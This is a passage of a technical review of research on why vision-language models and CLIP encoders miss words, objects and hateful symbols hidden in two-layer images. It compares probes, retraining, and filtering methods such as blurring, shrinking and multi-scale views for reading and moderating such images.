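Hateful messages are hard to probe for partly because they have no shape in common. One hateful symbol may look more like a digit than like another hateful symbol. A linear probe could still separate them in principle if each message shifted the embedding in its own independent direction, because a single linear boundary could then put any chosen set of messages on one side. But the probe would have to learn those directions from only about 20 training images per message, and faint shifts are hard to learn from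 so few. A probe that distinguishes two particular words would be a fairer test of whether the encoder preserves the difference between them.

Fine-tuning produces new embeddings from the original pixels, so the 93.8 percent score shows that CLIP's architecture can learn to represent these messages, but it doesn't measure how well the original embeddings represented them. The score may also depend on the encoder having seen the same messages in training. If the researchers divided the set by image rather than by message, nearly every message in the test images also appeared in training, and the encoder could have learned the 62 messages one by one.

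### A higher score from a frozen encoder

Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, extracted considerably more information from a frozen CLIP encoder. Their system also uses filtered copies of each picture, but a version given only the original distinguished hateful from harmless two-layer images with a balanced accuracy of 79.5 percent.

The system treats the task as retrieval, which here means finding the best match in a library of known messages. The library holds a plain rendering, called a template, of each message. CLIP ViT-B/32 embeds the picture and every template, and a small trained network converts each embedding into a new vector of length one. With only the original picture, the score for template j is

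Sⱼ = τ(zₓ·zⱼ)

where zₓ is the picture's new vector, zⱼ is the template's, and τ is a scaling number. The template with the highest score is the system's guess at the message. Another small network reads zₓ and decides whether the picture is harmful. The system learns both tasks at once, while CLIP's weights stay fixed.

This score is 17 points above that of the linear probe, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

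| | Linear probe | Retrieval system, original picture only |
|---|---|---|
| Way of reading the embedding | Linear | Small non-linear networks |
| What it learns to predict | Hateful or harmless | Harmful or harmless, and which message |
| Harmless images | Digits, objects and words | Digits |
| Division of the data | 80 percent training, 20 percent test | 70 percent training, 15 validation, 15 test, by message |

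A non-linear network can use information that a linear probe misses, and naming the message gives it more to learn from than a yes-or-no label does. Using only digits as harmless content probably also makes the task easier. Splitting the data by message should make it harder, since the test messages don't appear in the training data.

The test symbols may not be entirely new, though. Qu and colleagues' 39 symbol images depict only 18 different symbols, so a test symbol could closely resemble one in the training data. Chen and Soydaner report that performance drops when they hold out whole families of symbols. The test may also include few harmless messages. If each digit counts as one message, 15 percent of ten digits is one or two, and the score on harmless images depends on how distinctive those are.

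The choice of encoder may matter too. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches than ViT-L/14, the version in Qu and colleagues' map, and a coarser grid could help or hurt, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference produced the extra 17 points. The 17-point figure is also inexact, because a variant that had the other branches but gave all the weight to the original picture scored 82.6 percent, and the full system's results varied by about three points between runs.

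Even so, 79.5 percent sets a minimum for what the frozen embedding contains. If half the images are harmful, knowing which ones are is worth one bit per image. A classifier with error rate e has extracted at least

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

The extracted information comes to 0.27 bits for the retrieval system and 0.04 bits for Qu and colleagues' linear probe. By the data processing inequality, the embedding must contain at least as much information as the classifier extracts from it. These figures don't set an upper limit, because a better classifier might extract more.

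Some of that information might not concern the message. Words, symbols and digits differ in size and stroke width, and a classifier could use those differences without recognising any word, symbol or digit. But the result holds up when the message is faint. On a harder set with all the harmless images and only the hateful messages that people had missed at first, the original-picture version scored 78.9 percent. Chen and Soydaner's result suggests that the hidden structure is faint for CLIP, although they describe it as "invisible in the original image".

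### Hidden objects in unfamiliar scenes

A probe may succeed on familiar scenes and fail on new ones. Hemmat and colleagues tested this with the part of IllusionBench that hides 16 kinds of object, a set of 6,864 images. They trained CLIP, with its ResNet-50 encoder, on five types of scene (clouds, forest, ocean, origami and sand dunes) and tested it on six others, including a medieval village and Times Square. The test silhouettes were also new, so CLIP couldn't succeed by memorizing a particular outline of a cat.

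Without further training, CLIP did very badly at matching images to phrases such as "a photo of a cat". It did better only in museum scenes, where the image generator had sometimes turned the hidden object into a sculpture, making it part of the surface scene. Prompt learning reached 13.62 percent accuracy, compared with 6.25 percent for random guessing among the 16 objects. A linear probe, which retrained only CLIP's last projection layer, reached 22.36 percent, and full fine-tuning reached 73.00 percent with the best of several training methods.

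Hemmat and colleagues conclude that CLIP's embeddings only partially capture shape, which fits the low probe scores. But the scores don't support their further inference that no linear boundary separates the test images by shape, because the probe learned its boundary in other scenes. If a hidden cat shifts the embedding one way among trees and another way among buildings, the objects might be separable within each kind of scene even though a probe trained on forests would fail in a city. Training and testing a probe on different images of the same scene would show whether this happens.

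The jump to 73 percent was on new scenes, so fine-tuning evidently taught the encoder features of hidden objects that don't depend on a particular background. The fine-tuning took only 1,000 training steps of 32 images each.

Rostamkhani and colleagues had also fine-tuned a version of CLIP on their two-layer images. According to the scores that Chen and Soydaner list, the tuned model identified 91.8 percent of the hidden digits, 83.9 percent of the clothing and 94.4 percent of the animals. Before fine-tuning, CLIP had identified 42.6 percent of the animals. The tuned model did better than people on clothing and slightly better on animals, but it had been trained on the same ten classes in each category that it was tested on.

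Solved examples in the prompt helped much less. They don't change the encoder or the language model, so they can only help a VLM use what it already has. Hemmat and colleagues gave five VLMs up to eight examples and found no substantial improvement in naming hidden shapes. LLaVA-NeXT answered correctly at least 97.9 percent of the time when its single example contained the same hidden shape as the test image, but it was apparently just copying the example's label.

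### Retraining one part of a vision-language model

All these results come from CLIP alone or from whole VLMs. Gao and colleagues looked for the faulty part inside one VLM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They retrained its encoder, its language model and the adapter that connects them, separately and together, on two-layer images and similar puzzles.

The table gives the percentage of images that each version solved on its first attempt and the percentage that it solved at least once in 32 attempts. HiddenText is the set of 150 two-layer images with hidden text. ColorBlind has 150 images in which coloured dots form a character among dots of other colours, like the plates in colour vision tests.

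| Parts retrained | HiddenText, first attempt | HiddenText, 32 attempts | ColorBlind, first attempt | ColorBlind, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Everything | 90.0 | 94.7 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| Encoder | 86.7 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 98.7 |
| Encoder and adapter | 82.0 | 94.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Language model | 0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 14.0 |
| Adapter | 0 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Retraining only the encoder raised the number of hidden texts the model read correctly on the first attempt from zero to 130 out of 150. Retraining only the language model or only the adapter left it at zero. The pattern held for a third set of puzzles, with characters bent and turned in three dimensions, where retraining only the encoder raised the score to 94.0 percent.

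To check whether retraining the language model worked properly on other tasks, Gao and colleagues used established tests of reading printed text, geometry and simple visual reasoning. Training error on these tests fell in much the same way whichever parts they retrained, but on the new puzzles it soon stopped falling unless they retrained the encoder.

This is the strongest evidence that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is responsible for its failure on hidden text. It shows that the original encoder doesn't supply the word in a form the rest of the model can easily learn to use. A whole language model can extract information far more flexibly than a linear probe, so the word must be faint, obscure or missing. Telling which would require a probe on the encoder's patch vectors, because fine-tuning can miss a weak signal.

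The scores for 32 attempts suggest such a signal but don't establish it. With a retrained language model, the VLM solved four of the hidden texts and 21 of the ColorBlind images at least once. With a retrained adapter, it solved eight hidden texts. But training also teaches a model which answers are likely, which makes 32 guesses more likely to include the right one. Running the same models on blank or unrelated pictures would show how many of these successes were guesses.

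The gains did not carry over to tasks in other visual styles, though Gao and colleagues report no scores for those tasks. They suspect that the retrained encoder memorised patterns specific to each task instead of learning a general way to see large shapes. Hemmat and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP did work on new scenes, but those came from the same image generator and contained the same 16 objects. Going from hidden text to coloured dots is a bigger change, and an encoder that has learned to ignore many kinds of scene may still fail on dots.

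### Is the information lost for good?

Gao and colleagues make a much broader claim than that one encoder needs better training. They argue that VLMs fail because they encode the picture first and reason afterwards, and that the passage into the language model's space loses spatial detail irreversibly. They write the limit on a model's error as

‖ŷ − y‖ ≤ L(ε_enc + ε_proj)

Here ŷ is the model's answer and y is the correct one. ε_enc is the distance between the encoder's output and an ideal representation for the task, and ε_proj is the part of the encoder's output that no method could reconstruct from the adapter's output. L is a constant that depends on the task.

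The formula gives a maximum for the error, so a large value on its right-hand side allows a large error but doesn't require one. To find a minimum, Gao and colleagues consider two different pictures that have exactly the same vector. If the pictures have different correct answers, the model can't get both right, even by reasoning in text. This is correct, and it also follows from the data processing inequality.

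To show that this happens, they assume that the adapter shrinks the differences between pictures with the same meaning but a different geometry:

‖g(f(x₁)) − g(f(x₂))‖ ≪ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖

where f is the encoder and g the adapter. But shrinking a difference isn't the same as removing it. An adapter that divided every vector by 100 would satisfy the inequality and lose nothing, because the next stage could multiply by 100. The two streets with a cosine of 0.98 are the same kind of case, since their vectors are very similar but still distinguishable. A small difference can of course drown in other variation, and then it is lost in practice. Whether that happens to a hidden word is something to measure, and the inequality can't settle it.

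Their own experiment also makes it unlikely that the adapter must lose the hidden text. When they retrained only the encoder, leaving the adapter and language model unchanged, the VLM read 86.7 percent of the hidden texts. The retrained encoder may represent a hidden word much as it represents printed text, which the adapter and language model already handle.

The retrained model also still encodes the picture once, before any reasoning and without seeing the question, so that order doesn't make hidden text unreadable. Gao and colleagues' best reply is that the retrained model transfers poorly to other styles, since an encoder that has to prepare for every possible question may always neglect some of them. This is a reasonable argument for letting a model process the picture again using the question. But it concerns how widely useful a fixed encoder can be, and doesn't suggest that such an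 encoder can't detect hidden words.

"Irreversible" is accurate only as long as the encoder stays frozen. Retraining it can recover the word, because the picture itself still contains it.

### When the language model ignores the encoder

Other research on VLMs suggests that the problem arises mainly after the encoder. In 2025, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues compared VLMs with direct readings of their own encoders on visual tasks such as judging depth, in a paper also called *Hidden in plain sight*. The VLMs did much worse than their encoders, often close to chance, and the researchers traced most of the problem to the language model's failure to use visual information available to it. Gao and colleagues cite this work, and in their overview of benchmarks they list its main bottleneck as the language model's integration of visual information.

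Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports a similar mismatch in six VLMs, among them LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. He blurred the part of an ordinary picture that a question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed:

VSI = KL(p(·|x, q) ‖ p(·|x_blur, q))

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. Here it compares a model's answer probabilities for a question about a picture with those for the same question when the relevant part of the picture is blurred. On three tests of visual perception, it was below 0.05 for 40 to 97 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the test, which means blurring made almost no difference to these answers.

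Zhang then took 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL had hardly reacted and trained linear probes on the encoders of all six VLMs. The probes distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, but the models' most likely next word changed in only 2 to 11 percent of cases. On a matched set of pictures where the answers were sensitive to blurring, the probes reached 86 to 91 percent and the answers changed more often, so the language models can respond to blurring.

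Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This exaggerates the mismatch, because a probe scores 50 percent by guessing. Rescaling Qwen3-VL's probe accuracy of 73.4 percent so that guessing counts as zero gives 0.47, which reduces its gap from 0.71 to about 0.44. An unchanged answer can also be correct. If a blurred dog is still recognisable, "yes" remains the right answer to whether there is a dog. A probe can detect the blur from the missing fine detail, without any information about the object.

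The blur results therefore show that a VLM can fail to use information in its encoder's output, but not that it does so with hidden words. A hidden word is a harder case because it is a faint, large-scale pattern, whereas blur removes local detail, and encoders register local differences well. Fu and colleagues' tasks are closer to reading hidden words in one respect, since judging depth requires information from a wide area, but their pictures have only one layer.

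For two-layer images, the evidence of unused information is weaker. CLIP's lead over LLaVA-1.5 on hidden animals could come from the language model, the connecting network or the two systems' different versions of CLIP. Unused information is unlikely to fully explain Qwen2.5-VL's failures, because retraining its language model should then have helped far more than it did.

Zhang's method could test this directly by using two pictures of the same street with different hidden words, instead of a clear and a blurred copy. One would train a probe on the VLM's own encoder to tell the two pictures apart. If the probe succeeds on new streets while the VLM gives the same answer to both pictures, the word has reached the encoder's output but the later stages have not used it.

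## What shrinking, blurring and filtering reveal

A filter changes the image that goes into an encoder, whereas a probe reads the encoder's output in a new way. If a model can read the hidden word OBEY once the fine detail is removed, its encoder can represent the letters and the model can recognize them, so the obstacle was the detail or the way the encoder handles it. Filters are also the simplest remedy, because they work even with closed models that outsiders cannot retrain.

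### How averaging brings out a faint shape

Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a hidden shape covers half of a picture and makes that half 0.1 brighter. The shape then puts every pixel 0.05 above or below the mean. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.05² = 0.0025. If the texture of the surface scene has a standard deviation of 0.25, its variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The shape's share of the total is

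0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0625) ≈ 4 percent

Now shrink the picture so that each new pixel is the average of a block of 8 × 8 old ones. The shape adds the same amount to every pixel in a block, except in blocks on its edge, so averaging leaves it almost unchanged. The texture partly cancels out. If the 64 texture values in a block are independent of one another, their average has a 64th of the variance, about 0.00098, and the shape's share becomes

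0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.00098) ≈ 72 percent

Blurring over the same area has a similar effect but keeps the number of pixels.

Averaging cancels real texture less well, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If the texture were made of uniform squares four pixels wide, a block of 8 × 8 pixels would contain only four independent values. The texture's variance would fall to 0.0156, and the shape's share would reach only 14 percent. Larger blocks would help until they became wider than the hidden strokes. Each block would then mix a stroke with its surroundings, and the shape would fade too. So the right amount of averaging depends on the size of the hidden shape and the coarseness of the scene's texture.

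### Shrinking the picture

Li and colleagues shrank the HC-Bench images from 512–1,440 pixels to 32–128 pixels. Unaided, the eleven VLMs they tested had found almost none of the hidden words and objects. With the smaller images, every model identified at least 91 percent of the words and of the objects. OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the larger Qwen2-VL got all 112 images right.

Accuracy is over 99 percent according to the paper's abstract, but the average across the models is about 97 percent for words and 98 percent for objects. Some of the remaining errors occurred because thin strokes in Chinese characters merged at low resolution, and others because rare objects, such as Cologne cathedral, have no distinctive outline at that size.

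The scores may be somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues don't say whether the scores include answers given after a hint, or whether each image was tried at one fixed size or at several within the range. Still, neither possibility could explain most of the improvement, since hints had hardly helped with the full-size images.

The range of 32 to 128 pixels comes from a single picture, which hides the words "New York". All five models tested could read the words within that range, and none could at larger sizes. Three could still read them below 32 pixels. A picture with smaller letters would presumably need less shrinking.

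Chen and Soydaner got the opposite result with a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B. When they shrank the HC-Bench images to 64 pixels on the long side, the model's score fell from 17.0 percent (19 images) to 2.7 percent (three images). They suggest that an image this small leaves too little for a small model to use. That may be part of the reason, but the difference is surprisingly large, given that the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family read every hidden word in Li and colleagues' test.

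The score for the untouched images is also odd, because Qwen2-VL-2B supposedly identified 16 of the 56 hidden objects, over five times as many as any of Li and colleagues' models. The two groups probably judged answers slightly differently, although Chen and Soydaner say they followed the original rules. The single size of 64 pixels may also have suited fewer images than a range of sizes would.

### Why contrast needs blur

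Squinting darkens the view as well as blurring it, so Li and colleagues also tried lowering the brightness and raising the contrast of the "New York" picture at full size. None of the five models could read the words at any of the three settings. A more elaborate treatment, which included edge detection and histogram equalisation, helped only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. (Histogram equalisation reassigns the grey levels so that all of them are about equally common, which spreads out a picture whose greys are crowded together.)

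Qu and colleagues, however, found contrast enhancement very useful. They tried blurring, shrinking, repeating the picture in a grid, converting it to grey, adjusting its contrast and extracting its edges, alone and in combination. The best treatment was a blur followed by histogram equalisation. With it, GPT-4o flagged 70 percent of hateful two-layer images, up from 3 percent, and the moderation classifier Q16 flagged 82 percent, up from 21 percent.

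The variance example explains why the blur has to come first. Raising the contrast multiplies every difference in brightness by the same factor c, and so multiplies both variances by c²:

c²·0.0025/(c²·0.0025 + c²·0.0625) ≈ 4 percent

After 8 × 8 averaging, the hidden shape accounts for 72 percent of the variance, but the picture has little contrast, because its overall standard deviation has dropped from 0.255 to 0.059. Stretching the contrast back to its original spread multiplies all the remaining differences by about 4.3. The step in brightness at the shape's edge grows from 0.1 to 0.43, and everything that competes with the shape is amplified by the same factor. Histogram equalisation doesn't stretch all greys equally, but it has much the same effect on such a picture.

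No single strength of blur suits every picture, though. When Tu and colleagues applied blur and equalisation to IlluChar's noise images, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on large characters rose from 0.6 to 42.6 percent. Its accuracy on small strings fell from 48.7 to 1.4 percent because the blur erased them along with the noise.

### Three strengths at once

Tu and colleagues' own method, SMSP (Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception), gives the model several filtered copies of the picture along with the original. To make a copy of an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, the program splits it into waves and keeps only those whose spatial frequency r, in cycles per image, satisfies

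r ≤ λ·min(H, W)/2

After filtering, the method turns the remaining waves back into a picture, shrinks it by a factor s, and pastes it in the middle of a white canvas of the original size. The filtering imitates squinting, and the shrinking imitates stepping back.

The strengths of the K copies follow a geometric progression from the strongest treatment to the mildest:

λᵢ = λ₁(λ_K/λ₁)^((i−1)/(K−1))

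and likewise for s. Tu and colleagues set the two ends of the progression by trying various values on the largest and smallest characters. They use three copies, and the prompt tells the model that all four pictures are views of the same image.

The table shows how each copy affects Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on IlluChar, with noise images and realistic scenes combined. The last three columns give the percentage of characters read correctly. The model also receives the original image in every row. The first row is calculated from the published scores for the separate backgrounds.

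| Copies added to the original | Highest frequency kept | Width on a 1,000-pixel canvas | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.3 | 10.0 | 44.6 |
| Strongest | 6 cycles | 100 pixels | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
| Middle | 12 cycles | 200 pixels | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Mildest | 25 cycles | 400 pixels | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| All three | 6, 12 and 25 cycles | 100, 200 and 400 pixels | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

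Each copy works best for characters of a particular size, as the averaging example suggests. Given all three copies, the model does about as well on each size as it does with the best single copy for that size, or slightly better. It evidently picks out the useful copy without any indication of which one that is. Across all sizes, its accuracy rises from 13.0 to 84.0 percent.

All six VLMs in the study improved, though by different amounts. The next table gives their accuracy with SMSP, in percent.

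| | Noise, large | Noise, medium | Noise, small | Scenes, large | Scenes, medium | Scenes, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.1 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.7 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 78.2 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| GLM-4.5V | 69.9 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 92.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.8 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 72.3 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.9 | 91.6 | 85.6 | 45.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
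| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.3 | 80.6 | 65.4 | 32.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 |

Without SMSP, no model read more than 5 percent of the large characters in either kind of image. With SMSP, large characters are still the hardest for every model, probably in part because most of them are Chinese. The strongest copy keeps six cycles across the whole picture, and a character 600 pixels wide spans only 3.6 of them. That leaves room for about four parallel strokes, while half of IlluChar's Chinese characters have 13 strokes or more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also misread about a quarter of the large characters on plain white.

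SMSP also worked on images from other collections. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 34.0 to 97.5 percent on Rostamkhani and colleagues' hidden animals, from 22.0 to 88.0 percent on their digits, and from 8.5 to 51.5 percent on their clothing, which people had also found hard. A single fixed blur followed by sharpening did almost as well on animals (93.5 percent) and clothing (50.5 percent), but less well on digits (71.5 percent). Using several blur strengths seems to help mainly when the hidden content varies in size.

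Tu and colleagues compared SMSP with nine other treatments on IlluChar. SMSP reached 87.3 percent accuracy in noise and 77.2 percent in realistic scenes, while the best of the others reached 61.1 and 32.2 percent. The comparison may favour SMSP, because its strength settings were chosen with IlluChar's character sizes in mind. Preparing the images as if for text-recognition software lowered accuracy in noise from 16.7 to 9.5 percent.

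Filtering also worked better on new material than extra training did. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 2,500 IlluChar images and tested it on the remaining 1,100. It improved, but less than the original model did with SMSP. On images that hid other kinds of content, the trained model did about as badly as before.

### Less detail or fewer tokens

Shrinking a picture removes fine detail and can also reduce the number of tokens that the hidden shape covers. Telling the two effects apart requires knowing whether the model resizes every picture to a fixed square, because resizing undoes the reduction in size but can't bring back the lost detail.

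| Treatment | Fine detail | Tokens for the whole picture | Tokens across a hidden letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher contrast | Kept | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Blur at full size | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shrink, then enlarge again | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shrink, for a model with a fixed input size | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shrink, for a model that keeps the picture's size | Removed | Fewer | Fewer |
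| Shrink and paste on a white canvas, as in SMSP | Removed | Unchanged for each view | Fewer |

*Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that presents the Turing Eye Test, compares two of these treatments by testing four VLMs on the hidden words of HiddenText. The first treatment shrinks each picture by averaging blocks of pixels. The second does the same, then enlarges the picture to its original size. With shrinking alone, accuracy gradually rose as the pictures got smaller, except that Claude's fell again at the strongest reductions. When the pictures were enlarged again, accuracy followed what the paper calls an "inverted bell-shaped curve", and its peak was lower than with shrinking alone.

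The later version of the paper reports that enlarging the shrunken pictures again hurts performance. All the models had scored zero on the untouched pictures at the first attempt, so their scores must have risen after shrinking and then fallen after enlarging. Enlarging therefore reduced the benefit of shrinking but didn't cancel it.

Gao and colleagues also changed their explanation between versions. In the first, they point out that shrinking simplifies each patch and reduces the number of patches, whereas enlarged copies have blurry, ambiguous strokes. In the later version, they conclude that the models rely on coarse meaning and superficial texture instead of true geometry. The earlier explanation fits the experiment better. Enlarging a small picture adds no information about the word and removes hardly any, so the difference in accuracy must come from how the models handle a larger,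 softer version of the same letters.

SMSP's components provide a similar comparison, with numbers. Tu and colleagues left out the filter or the shrinking and tested Qwen3-VL-8B again:

| Treatment of the three copies | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only, at full size | 42.8 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| Shrink and paste only | 31.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| Both | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

The first row is the most informative because filtering removes detail but leaves the characters at their original size. Filtering alone raised accuracy from about 1 to 43 percent on large characters and from 10 to 89 percent on medium ones. Competing detail is therefore a major cause of the failure in its own right. Shrinking the images after filtering added hardly anything for medium and small characters but another 34 percentage points for large ones. So the number of tokens a character covers also seems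 to matter, mostly when it is high.

The second row doesn't isolate size in the same way. A picture 100 pixels wide can hold at most 50 cycles across its width, so shrinking a picture also filters it, though less strongly than the separate filter does.

Shrinking may also help after filtering because it narrows soft edges. With a limit of six cycles per image, the quickest change from dark to light takes half a cycle, or about 83 pixels. Each of Qwen3-VL-8B's tokens is about 32 pixels across, so the edge of a stroke spreads over nearly three tokens. Shrinking the picture to a tenth of its width narrows that edge to about eight pixels, so it fits inside one token and looks more like the edge of ordinary print.

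Results on plain characters suggest that size also matters by itself. On images of large black characters on white, which have no background to remove, SMSP raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 87.1 to 95.3 percent, GPT-5.2's from 77.2 to 87.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75.0 to 86.6 percent. Some of the gain might come from being given four pictures instead of one. The small strings can't be used to test this because accuracy on them had little room to improve.

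Still, LLaVA-1.5 read 91 percent of the hidden words in Li and colleagues' small copies, although it uses the same number of tokens for every picture. The softness may have done less harm because the model enlarges small pictures to only 336 pixels, rather than 1,000 or more.

### False alarms

Tu and colleagues told the models that every picture contained a hidden character, and Li and colleagues' images all had hidden content. Neither study shows how often a model would falsely report hidden content in a filtered picture of an ordinary street.

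Qu and colleagues likewise tested the filters only on hateful images. A blurred picture with strong contrast may look gloomy whatever it contains, and that could be enough for Q16 to flag it. If Q16 flagged 62 percent of filtered harmless images as well as 82 percent of the hateful ones, its balanced accuracy would be only 60 percent.

Chen and Soydaner measured balanced accuracy on hateful two-layer images mixed with harmless ones that hide digits. Simple rules based on a single fixed filter reached at most about 60 percent. Some filters made more of the hateful images detectable but also caused more false alarms. These rules didn't involve GPT-4o or Q16, so the result can't be used to estimate those systems' false-alarm rates, but it shows why detections alone are not enough to judge a filter.

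Their own system, Adaptive View Retrieval, makes seven views of each picture. Besides the original, there is a heavily blurred view, a view with slight blur and stronger contrast, and one that traces edges and closes small gaps in them. The other three try to separate a figure from its background: a black-and-white mask, the reverse of that mask, and the figure in its original colours on a neutral background. The program makes the same seven views of every template. It compares vectors just as the version with only the original picture does, but the score for template j now adds up the matches over all the views:

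Sⱼ = τ Σₖ αₖ(zₓ⁽ᵏ⁾·zⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where zₓ⁽ᵏ⁾ and zⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ are the vectors for view k of the picture and the template, and τ is a scaling number. The weights αₖ add up to one. A small network sets them separately for each picture, so the system can rely on the blurred view for one image and on the mask for another. A further network uses the weighted vectors to decide whether the picture is harmful.

The system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2 percent, compared with 79.5 percent using only the original view. Most of the improvement came from the extra views, since a version that gave all seven views equal weight scored 89.1 percent. Chen and Soydaner attribute the success to the system's ability to choose views for each picture, but the learned weights added about four points, not much more than the three-point spread between training runs.

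Adaptive View Retrieval was trained on this task and the single-filter rules were not, so the gap between 93.2 and 60 percent does not fairly measure the benefit of using seven views instead of one. A better comparison would be a system trained with only the blurred view. It might do well, because the full system usually gave that view the most weight, particularly when the hidden message was faint.

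In the test, the system made 58 errors on 1,170 images. The published rates imply that 990 of the images were hateful and 180 harmless. The system missed 41 of the hateful images (4.1 percent) and wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless ones (9.4 percent). Most of the misses were faint symbols, which the system sometimes matched to a digit.

On a real platform, hateful two-layer images would be far rarer. If 100 of 100,000 pictures were such images, the system would find about 96 of them. If it also flagged 9.4 percent of the rest, it would raise about 9,400 false alarms, and only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The false-alarm rate may be much lower for ordinary pictures than for hidden digits, which resemble hidden symbols more closely, but Chen and Soydaner didn't test ordinary pictures.

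Qwen2-VL-2B achieved their highest score, 98.2 percent on HC-Bench, using the seven views. But an image counted as correct if the model gave a valid answer for any of the views, so wrong answers for the others didn't lower the score. A user who didn't know the hidden word would still have to work out which answer was right.

### Damage to ordinary pictures

Filtering out the street to reveal OBEY also removes whatever a user might want to know about the street. Tu and colleagues measured this loss with Qwen3-VL-8B on three standard sets of questions about pictures. SimpleVQA has factual questions, MMStar has multiple-choice questions covering a range of visual skills, and RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

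| Input | SimpleVQA | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 47.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| Blur and sharpening | 14.5 | 26.5 | 45.5 |
| Blur and histogram equalisation | 9.5 | 24.0 | 45.5 |
| SMSP without the original picture | 5.0 | 25.5 | 44.0 |
| SMSP with the original picture | 46.5 | 68.0 | 71.0 |

Replacing the picture with filtered copies makes the model's answers much worse. On MMStar, where questions mostly have four answer options, the scores are no better than guessing. Adding the copies alongside the original picture lowers the scores little or not at all. All the scores are multiples of half a percent, which suggests about 200 questions per test. At that size, a difference of three points could easily be chance.

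Fixed filters can also damage clean text. Blur and histogram equalisation cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on small black text strings on a white background from 97.1 to 10.0 percent, while its accuracy with SMSP was 97.9 percent.

A filter can even lower the accuracy of an encoder that has already learned to detect hidden content. After Rostamkhani and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on their two-layer images, it recognised 94.4 percent of the hidden animals in the original pictures but 88.7 percent in blurred ones. Presumably it had learned to use detail that the blur removed.

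### Models that choose their own filters

In all of these experiments, researchers or a fixed program decided how to change the picture, so the results don't show whether a VLM with image-processing tools would shrink a suspicious picture without being told to. But they give some idea of what it would need to get right.

Choosing the right kind of change is difficult. Tools for examining pictures often enlarge part of them, which helps with small objects. *Know When to Zoom* found this for photographs cut into tiles. A large hidden word calls for shrinking the picture instead. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B several crops of each picture, it read 16.1 percent of the characters in realistic scenes, compared with 77.2 percent with SMSP.

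The model would also have to try more than one strength, since the mildest of SMSP's copies alone revealed only 15 percent of the large characters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, three extra views increased the input from 1,023 to 2,949 tokens, but the time per picture rose only from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds. At that speed, a moderation service could add filtered views to every picture instead of relying on the model to detect which ones might hide something.

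Even when given suitable views, GPT-5.2 read only about half of the characters in realistic scenes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about 42 percent. Both models would probably have similar limits if a tool produced the same views.

Gao and colleagues object to tools on other grounds. They regard them as an addition to the model and not as visual reasoning, because the model reaches the picture only through separate commands. They propose that a model should instead query its visual representation repeatedly as it reasons:

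aₜ = A(z, Q(sₜ); x), sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the reasoning at step t, and Q turns it into a visual query. A uses the query to retrieve information aₜ from z, the encoder's vectors for the picture x, and U uses aₜ to update the reasoning. Reportedly, no existing model fully works this way.

Whether A can recover hidden words depends largely on whether it goes back to the picture itself. If z doesn't contain the word, the data processing inequality implies that A can't recover it from z, however many queries it makes. A tool that shrinks the picture avoids this problem because the encoder then produces new vectors from the pixels. Gao and colleagues' results show that this works for HiddenText without any change to the model's design. Their case for a new design may be stronger for their other puzzles, such as characters made of coloured dots, for which they report no tests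 of filters.
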